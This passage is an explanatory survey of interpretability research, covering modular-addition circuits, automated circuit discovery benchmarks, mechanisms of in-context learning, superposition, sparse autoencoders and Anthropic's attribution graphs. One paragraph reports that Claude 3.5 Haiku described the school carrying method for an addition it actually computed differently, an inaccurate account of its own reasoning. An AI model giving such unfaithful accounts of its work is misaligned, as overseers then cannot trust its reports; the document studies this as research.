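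Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and activations and tested whether the model depended on them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency closely matched the neuron's activations. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing all but the five frequencies from the output lowered the loss by 70%, so the others had been adding noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies from the feed-forward layer's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

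The explanation also clarified a sudden jump in ability. The model memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about pass 10,000 and then rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the five frequencies did on their own and found that the rotation method developed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

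A different network may solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced different circuits. It also reviews work in which one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than transformers use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how the waves emerge from random starting weights in a network without attention. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a model that, unlike a language model, does a single task with a single circuit.

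### Finding circuits automatically

Automatic methods aim to reduce this labour. One of the first, ACDC, goes through the model from output to input, patches each connection in turn and drops those that hardly affect the result. It needs a separate run for every connection, which takes too long in a large model.

Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching every activation at once. It calculates slopes the same way training does, then multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. If an activation would change from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. The estimate fails when the slope doesn't predict the effect of a large change. For example, an induction head may give one position a weight of 0.9999, so that a small change in the key has almost no effect, although a large change would redirect the head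 completely. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two inputs.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods on four models and four tasks: the indirect object, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and the ARC science questions. For each method, they built circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measured

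faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference in score between the right answer and the answer for the patched-in input. The table shows how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. A dash means that the method was too slow to run.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
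|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The version with integrated gradients performed best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, possibly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it. It also tests connections one at a time, and their separate effects may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

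The low scores make the methods look better than they are. The average weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up only 1% of it. A method could score about 0.01 even if all its circuits below that size failed completely, and small circuits are the ones people have a chance of understanding. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, the best method ranked a real connection above a false one 81% of the time. The method with the best overall average did so 71% of the time, and exact patching only 28%, which is worse than chance.

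*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on this benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did dropping connections that seemed to help on some samples of the data and hurt on others, but the gains were mostly small. On Llama-3.1's colour questions, dropping unstable connections did much worse than plain attribution patching, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 (lower is better).

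Researchers are now working on the weaknesses that the indirect-object circuit exposed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a search that accounts for interactions between components, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts a separate circuit for each prompt to see how consistent a task's circuits are. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes it easier to test a circuit in several ways by combining thirteen discovery methods and six kinds of check in one program.

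An automatic method returns a list of heads, feed-forward layers and connections, but someone still has to find out what each part does. Barez and colleagues note that such large components are mostly hard to interpret, which is one reason some newer methods build circuits from learned features instead. Language models can do some of the interpreting, but known circuits are a poor test of how well they do it, because a model may only be recalling the paper that described the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the indirect-object circuit, described the name-mover and S-inhibition heads from memory and wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic.

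## What happens inside the model during few-shot learning

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples in its prompt or only used them to identify a task it already knew. To see how models use such examples, researchers have since put wrong answers into them, trained small transformers on tasks with known solutions, and removed or transplanted activations.

### Recognising a task from training

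*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) turned the idea of recognition into a mathematical theory. The theory assumes that every training document has a hidden "concept" that determines how its text continues. In short biographies, for example, the name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish".

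The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The examples change the last factor. Suppose the right concept starts with a probability of 1%, and each example is ten times as probable under it as under the alternatives. The concept's probability then rises to about 50% after two examples, 91% after three and 99% after four. The examples make it more probable that a nationality comes next, but they contain no information about Marie Curie.

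Few-shot prompts join separate examples in ways that training documents rarely do. A biography, for instance, would rarely put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. They also trained small transformers and LSTMs on artificial text generated from hidden concepts. Both kinds of model learned to use examples in a prompt, but in some settings the examples made predictions worse. A single example also made GPT-3's predictions worse on LAMBADA.

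The proof assumes that the prompt's task is among the training concepts, so it cannot explain how a model would learn a new one. It also describes an ideal predictor that fits its training text exactly, and does not specify which parts of a network do the inference. Later theories, which *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reviews, relax some of the assumptions. One of these theories bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that generates the text and τ is the length of the context.

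### Examples with wrong answers

If examples mostly identify a task, their answers may not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced every label with a random one, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six of them for the two largest models.

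Random labels lowered scores by between 0 and 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes to the examples often cost more, in tests on GPT-J and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for few-shot prompts:

| Change to the examples | Typical fall in score, in points |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | 0 to 5 |
| Sentences from an unrelated source | 3 to 16 |
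| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 |

The last row applies when the model predicts the label from the text. When Min and colleagues instead had the models choose the label that made the text most probable, using random words as labels lowered performance by at most 2 points.

With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so the researchers also tested examples whose labels were all wrong. GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement that examples normally gave it in multiple-choice tests, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points. Several models also scored barely above chance on many of the classification datasets, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

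In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues found that some larger models do follow the labels in their examples. They reversed those labels for six two-way classification tasks but kept the true labels for scoring, so a model that followed its examples would score below 50%. With correct labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3%, so reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. With all the labels reversed, it scored 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, which fits Min and colleagues' result for the same family.

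Comparing GPT-3 with text-davinci-002 does not isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had trained the newer model further and had not disclosed its size. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, since all three sizes had the same training data. The smallest hardly followed reversed labels, while a larger one followed them enough that its accuracy fell as low as 31%. Training after pretraining also matters, since versions of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions did not fall clearly below chance accuracy even when every label was reversed.

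*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that Llama and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. Small average drops in performance from random labels therefore do not show that models ignore the labels.

A model that learns from a prompt to write "negative" for a good review already learned in training which reviews are good, so the prompt supplies only the new meaning of the label. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested something closer to a new task by asking models to separate lists of numbers into two arbitrary groups called "Foo" and "Bar". Sufficiently large models could do this, although neither the labels nor the numbers had a familiar meaning that would reveal the rule.

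### Copying what came before

To follow a new label, a model has to move information from the examples to the position where it writes its answer. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, could do this. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They suggested that the match can be approximate. For example, a head might find a review that resembles the new one and copy its label.

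The paper measures in-context learning as the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. Scores are negative because the model predicts later tokens better. A score of −0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Unlike few-shot accuracy, this measure covers every use of earlier text, such as repeating a name or keeping to the topic.

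In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* also changed in ways consistent with copying. They became better at completing "Dursley" after seeing it before, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

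Olsson and colleagues then made induction heads easier to form. Normally a head needs help from an earlier layer to find out which token came before each position. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets the number s, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models showed the rise in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. Removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all of the models' in-context learning.

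Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, from interventions | strong, from interventions | medium, mostly from correlations |
| They account for most of it | strong, from interventions | medium, from interventions | medium, from correlations |

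"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not remove heads from its full-scale models. In those models, another change in the same period could have produced both the induction heads and the better use of context. For example, the layers may have just learned to use each other's outputs, which would allow many mechanisms besides induction heads. The mechanism may also have changed later in training, even though the score stayed constant after the transition.

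Later experiments confirm the role of induction heads on tasks close to copying. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer had to choose between two labels in its prompt. It picked one at random until induction heads formed, then reached 99.99% accuracy. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and severely hurt it in one with 3 billion, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

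### Learning a function from its examples

Copying cannot solve a problem whose answer is a number that isn't in the prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters only on such problems. Each prompt used a new linear function y = w · x, where w and x are lists of 20 random numbers. The model received pairs of x and y and had to predict y for a new x.

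Twenty examples are just enough to determine w exactly, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, has no error from that point. The transformer's average squared error, divided by 20, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memory cannot explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million functions used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. In another test, Garg and colleagues trained a model on only 10,000 functions. The closest of these would have given an error of about 0.5, but the model did about as well as before.

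The transformer had therefore learned a method for fitting linear functions. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews evidence from Akyürek and colleagues that transformers trained this way can imitate several known methods, including gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train neural networks.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step. Suppose a prompt has N examples, and a linear model starts with all its weights at zero. Its loss is

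L(w) = (1 / 2N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights to

w = (η / N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is therefore

w · x = (η / N) Σᵢ (xᵢ · x) yᵢ

An attention head without softmax computes the same thing, without having to store w, if its query is x, its keys are the xᵢ, its values are the yᵢ, and its output table multiplies the result by η / N.

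If the two examples are (1, 0) with the answer 2 and (0, 1) with the answer 3, the function that fits both has w = (2, 3), so the right answer for (1, 1) is 5. One gradient step with η = 1 gives w = (1, 1.5) and a prediction of 2.5. The attention head computes a dot product of 1 for each example, adds the values 2 and 3, and halves the sum, which also gives 2.5.

A second layer can take another step if the first layer has also replaced each example's answer with its remaining error, here 1 and 1.5. The second layer adds half their sum, 1.25, to the prediction, which rises to 3.75. This is exact only if each example can read from all the others, which a causal mask would prevent.

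Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers from random starting weights. A single layer learned the weights in their construction, up to a difference in scale, and continued to match gradient descent on inputs outside its training range. Deeper models outperformed plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. When x and y were separate tokens, as they would be in ordinary text, the first layer learned to copy each pair into one position, and the second layer then performed the gradient step. Induction heads also rely on an earlier layer to copy information between positions.

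These small models were trained on the same kind of regression problem they were tested on, whereas pretrained language models are trained mostly on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the result does not carry over to pretrained language models. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key tables to be zero, and the real tables have far fewer zeros. The construction's factor η / N also has to change with the number of examples, which fixed weights do not do by themselves.

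Shen and colleagues then compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's few-shot predictions changed with the order. They were also more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. For news classification with four examples, the ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and few-shot prompting than between two few-shot runs with different orders. Fine-tuning on eight film-review sentences gave 49% accuracy, and fine-tuning on 512 gave only 75%.

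This is good evidence against the broad claim that few-shot prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald's mechanism, in which the layers fit a small linear model to their own activations without changing the network's weights. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this mechanism by fine-tuning the value table of a single layer, but they could not test every part of the network where such a linear model might be. It is still unclear whether language models do anything like gradient descent on the examples in their prompts.

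### Training data that leads to in-context learning

A transformer's design makes in-context learning possible, but the training data seem to determine whether it develops and in what form. Xie and colleagues trained models on artificial text and found that in-context learning developed only when the text contained hidden concepts that stayed the same throughout a document. If the topic of a text never helped to predict the next sentence, a model would gain nothing by inferring it.

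Shen and colleagues describe two other proposals. Chan and colleagues attributed in-context learning to properties of the data such as burstiness, the tendency of a word to occur several times in one text and then hardly at all in others. For example, a rare surname may recur throughout a news story. The weights may contain little about that name, so a model can predict the text better by using the name's earlier occurrences. Raventós and colleagues found that the method a transformer learns can change abruptly as its training tasks become more diverse. A model trained on few tasks can do well by choosing among those it has memorised, but a general method becomes more useful as the variety of tasks grows.

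Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial data. Few groups can afford to train a large language model several times on different text to see which parts of the data matter.

### One vector for a whole task

Two groups looked for a representation of the task in the activations of pretrained models. One of them, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples, replacing the vector at the arrow with the saved one. If the saved vector represents the task of naming a food's color, the model should answer "Yellow".

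Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using the vector preserved roughly 80 to 90% of the normal few-shot accuracy. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%. The later layers no longer had access to the examples, so the vector must have contained most of the information needed for the task.

Hendel and colleagues also tested vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, LLaMA capitalised the letter in 77% of cases. When the examples showed the past tense but the vector came from a task using the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. The vector largely determined the output, even though the model still had access to the examples.

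In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues traced such vectors to particular attention heads. For each task, they recorded every head's average output on normal few-shot prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its stored average, and scored the head by how much the probability of the right answer rose. A rise from 0.10 to 0.25 would give a score of 0.15. In GPT-J, they added the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448 and called the sum a function vector.

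The table shows accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English–French translation, before and after Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
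| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

They used only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so the percentages are shares of those questions. The scores on shuffled examples agree with Min and colleagues' finding. A list of countries and capitals suggests the task even if every capital is next to the wrong country.

A function vector for antonyms also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued text of the form "The word 'x', means", adding the vector raised the share of continuations that contained the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow. A single vector could hardly contain the French translation of every English word, so a function vector for translation must mostly select knowledge already in the model's weights.

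Function vectors therefore look like evidence for recognition, but a vector could also carry something newly learned. In Garg's problems, for example, one vector could easily hold the 20 numbers in w. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reviews work in which such vectors emerged in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data, and proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. Researchers still understand little about how models form and use these vectors.

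Reading a task off its vector is also difficult. One technique, the logit lens, passes the vector through the unembedding table to turn it into words. Hendel and colleagues tried this on some vectors and found relevant words, such as "English" for a translation task. But *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors that can steer a model even though the logit lens cannot decode them.

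### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

By 2023, researchers had two candidates for the attention heads behind few-shot learning: induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head twice, once by how well it copied repeated sequences of random tokens and once by Todd's measure, and took the top 2% of each list.

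The two lists shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But a head near the top of one list usually scored higher than at least 90% of heads on the measure used for the other. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove heads that help produce function vectors, and earlier studies had not allowed for this.

Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time keeping the best heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it much more, and the gap grew with model size. Induction heads usually mattered more on the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, though this difference shrank in larger models. Much of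 the disagreement between the two papers therefore came from using "in-context learning" to mean both learning a task from a few examples and predicting later tokens better than earlier ones.

The test slightly favours function-vector heads, because Todd's measure selects heads that raise the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by choosing heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another. The heads they classed as induction heads were those best at literal copying. If other heads do the approximate matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind, the experiment would not have removed them.

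In the Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and continued to rise afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the copying done by induction heads may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism in function-vector heads. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form.

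An October 2026 paper, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on an ordinary transformer, a transformer that gained layers during training, and a transformer that runs some of its layers several times. In all three, removing function-vector heads again hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. On ordinary web text, removing induction heads did more damage later in the text, and in the two unusual models it eventually did more damage than removing function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy also depended more on induction heads in those two models than in the ordinary one, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head varies with how developers build and train a model.

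### Which account fits which task

The recognition account best fits translation, antonyms and capital cities. The answers come from the weights, and a single vector can replace most of the examples. Classification with familiar labels is also mostly recognition, though a large model may also take the meaning of the labels from the prompt. If the labels are "Foo" and "Bar", the model has to get their meaning from the prompt, because nothing in training links those words to the categories.

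A model completes a name or phrase it has already read by copying it, and induction heads are the best-supported mechanism for this. Induction heads probably also account for much of the general improvement in predictions over a long text. Evidence for a learned algorithm is strongest in transformers trained only on numerical functions. A language model that sorts lists of numbers into new groups must also work something out from its examples, but the experiments do not show whether it uses gradient descent.

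Learning and recognition are also less distinct than Brown and colleagues' question suggests. Garg's transformer had not been trained on the particular function in its prompt, so in that sense it learned something new. But it had been trained on millions of linear functions, so one could equally say it identified which linear function the prompt was using. Xie's theory allows for a continuous range of concepts, so it could describe the same behaviour as recognition.

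Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers. They left open whether a single vector would be enough for multi-step arithmetic, one of the tasks that made GPT-3's few-shot results surprising.

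## Finding the concepts a model represents

Researchers can find a function vector because they already know which task to look for. A model trained on ordinary text must also represent many things that nobody has listed, such as the language of a passage, the person it describes or a bug in some code. To find these, researchers need a unit that is smaller than an attention head and means the same thing each time it is active.

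### Neurons and probes

One place to look for concepts is in individual neurons, the intermediate numbers in a feed-forward layer. A few neurons are easy to interpret, like the quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in an LSTM, but most are not. One neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in an image classifier responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A network may also spread one concept over several units, an idea that Barez and colleagues trace to work by Hinton and others in 1986.

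A probing classifier, or probe, looks for a concept across all the neurons at once. It is a small separate model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, a linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the activation vector and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. If the probe does well on new sentences, h contains information about number. Between 2016 and 2019, studies of this kind produced a long catalogue of what one can extract from activations, including parts of speech, semantic roles and the length of a sentence.

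A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose h has two entries, the first marking English text and the second marking long sentences, and the rest of the network computes 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can tell perfectly from h₂ whether a sentence is long, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the output. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations, as in activation patching. A flexible probe may also compute the property itself instead of reading it from h. One check is to give words random labels and see whether the same probe can learn those too. Probes are also limited to properties that researchers have thought to label.

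### More features than dimensions

In the Anthropic paper *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed a reason for polysemantic neurons. They suggested that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, and fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement they called superposition.

Their toy network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

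h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In one experiment, a network using ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When all the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

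Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the dot products between them are cos 72°, or about 0.31, and cos 144°, or about −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the dot products of h with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the other four, so the network recovers the right one. Slightly longer vectors would bring the 0.69 up to 1.

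This can fail when two features are active at once. If the first and third are active, the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the bias and ReLU, only the second output is nonzero, though the second feature was not active. How much error superposition causes therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

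Most properties of text are rare. Few passages are about DNA, and very few of those are in Korean. A real model also has much more room for features than the toy network, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04. If language models use superposition, each neuron contributes to the directions of many features and so responds to unrelated things. The toy network shows that training can produce superposition when features are sparse, but Elhage and colleagues defined those features themselves, so the result does not show that language models represent their features this way.

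### Sparse autoencoders

If only a few features are active at a time, it may be possible to recover them by looking for a large dictionary of directions in which every activation vector is the sum of a few entries. Barez and colleagues note that this builds on decades of research on sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − d) + b)

x̂ = W_d f + d

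Here x is an activation vector from the language model, f is a much longer list of feature values, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The vector d is a fixed offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers keep each column of W_d at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the feature values smaller.

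Suppose that d is zero, x is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct x with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total activity of 7, or with 5 of the third alone. The penalty favours the single feature, but it also makes the values too small. With λ = 1, the best value for the third feature is 4.5 instead of 5. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

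In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers trained such an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, web requests and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers also had a language model describe each feature and neuron, then tested how well a model could predict their activity from the descriptions. The predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. Artificially activating a feature changed the transformer's text in the expected way.

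Some features seemed strangely specific. One was active on the word "the", mostly in writing about materials science. It makes more sense as a prediction of the next word, because it raises the scores of words such as "magnetic" and "coupling". The number of features also depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers choose. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and the method doesn't determine which level of detail the model itself uses.

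In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The largest of three dictionaries had about 34 million features, all for a single layer in the middle of the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers set it to ten times its highest normal value, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code. Turning it up made the model predict an error message for correct code, and turning it down made the model continue as if a real bug were not there.

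These tests show that the directions affect what the model writes, which a probe cannot show. But the researchers set the features to values far outside their normal range, so the results are weaker evidence of what the features do in ordinary use. The dictionary was also incomplete. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Roughly 65% of the dictionary's entries were never active in a large sample of text.

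### From features to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the features there lead to features in later layers. The feed-forward layers in between make those connections hard to trace, for the same reason that Elhage and colleagues left them out of their 2021 account of small transformers.

A transcoder replaces a feed-forward layer with a sparse imitation of it. It has the same form as an autoencoder, but training compares its output with what the feed-forward layer computes from x, not with x itself:

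‖FFN(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Each neuron in the original layer mixes many features, while each unit of the transcoder ideally represents one. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Anthropic used transcoders whose features can write to their own layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

For each prompt, the researchers then froze the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done, along with the scaling in the normalisation steps. With these fixed, a feature's effect on the input to a later feature is its value multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. A feature with a value of 2 and an overlap of 0.4 contributes 0.8. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each contribution, and runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted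 token. It also has error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers removed the weak arrows and grouped similar features by hand.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated other features that make the model likely to name a capital city, and both groups raised the score of "Austin". A weaker path led straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model also relied partly on a direct association between the two cities.

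To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because the researchers inserted a state and the model gave its capital. Their companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports similar results for other states.

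The same paper describes how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying a 1, so this is another case where its written explanation did not match its computation. A poor estimate would sometimes make the answer wrong by exactly ten, which would look like a forgotten carry. GPT-3 made many such errors, but nobody has traced its computation to see whether this is the reason.

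Anthropic's researchers found that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs cover only part of the computation, because the error nodes leave some of it unexplained and the researchers removed small contributions.

Attribution graphs also don't explain how the attention weights were computed, because the method freezes them. A graph can show that a head carried the Texas feature to the last position, but not why the head attended to the position it carried the feature from. For an induction head, such as the one that completes "Dursley", the choice of where to attend is almost all of what needs explaining.

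In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns by interactions between features. The score between two positions is xᵢW_QKxⱼᵀ. If xᵢ is a sum of features with values fₐ and directions uₐ, and xⱼ is a sum with values g_b and directions u_b, the score becomes

Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (uₐ W_QK u_bᵀ)

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so a large term might show that a head reads from "ley" because a feature for "the current token is Durs" matches one for "the previous token was Durs". If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 terms for every head and every pair of positions. The sum also explains only the score, and softmax makes the final weight depend on the scores of all the other positions too.

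Another risk is that a transcoder can match the outputs of the layer it replaces while computing them differently. It is trained to match those outputs using few active features, which doesn't guarantee that it learns the same mechanism. Anthropic's paper *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, also from July 2025, examines how this can happen.

### Training a model to be easier to trace

All these methods try to separate the concepts in a model after it has been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues classify such work as interpretability by design.

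The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing accuracy. In the quotation task, one neuron in the first feed-forward layer detected quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determined the prediction. A person can check this whole mechanism by following the remaining weights.

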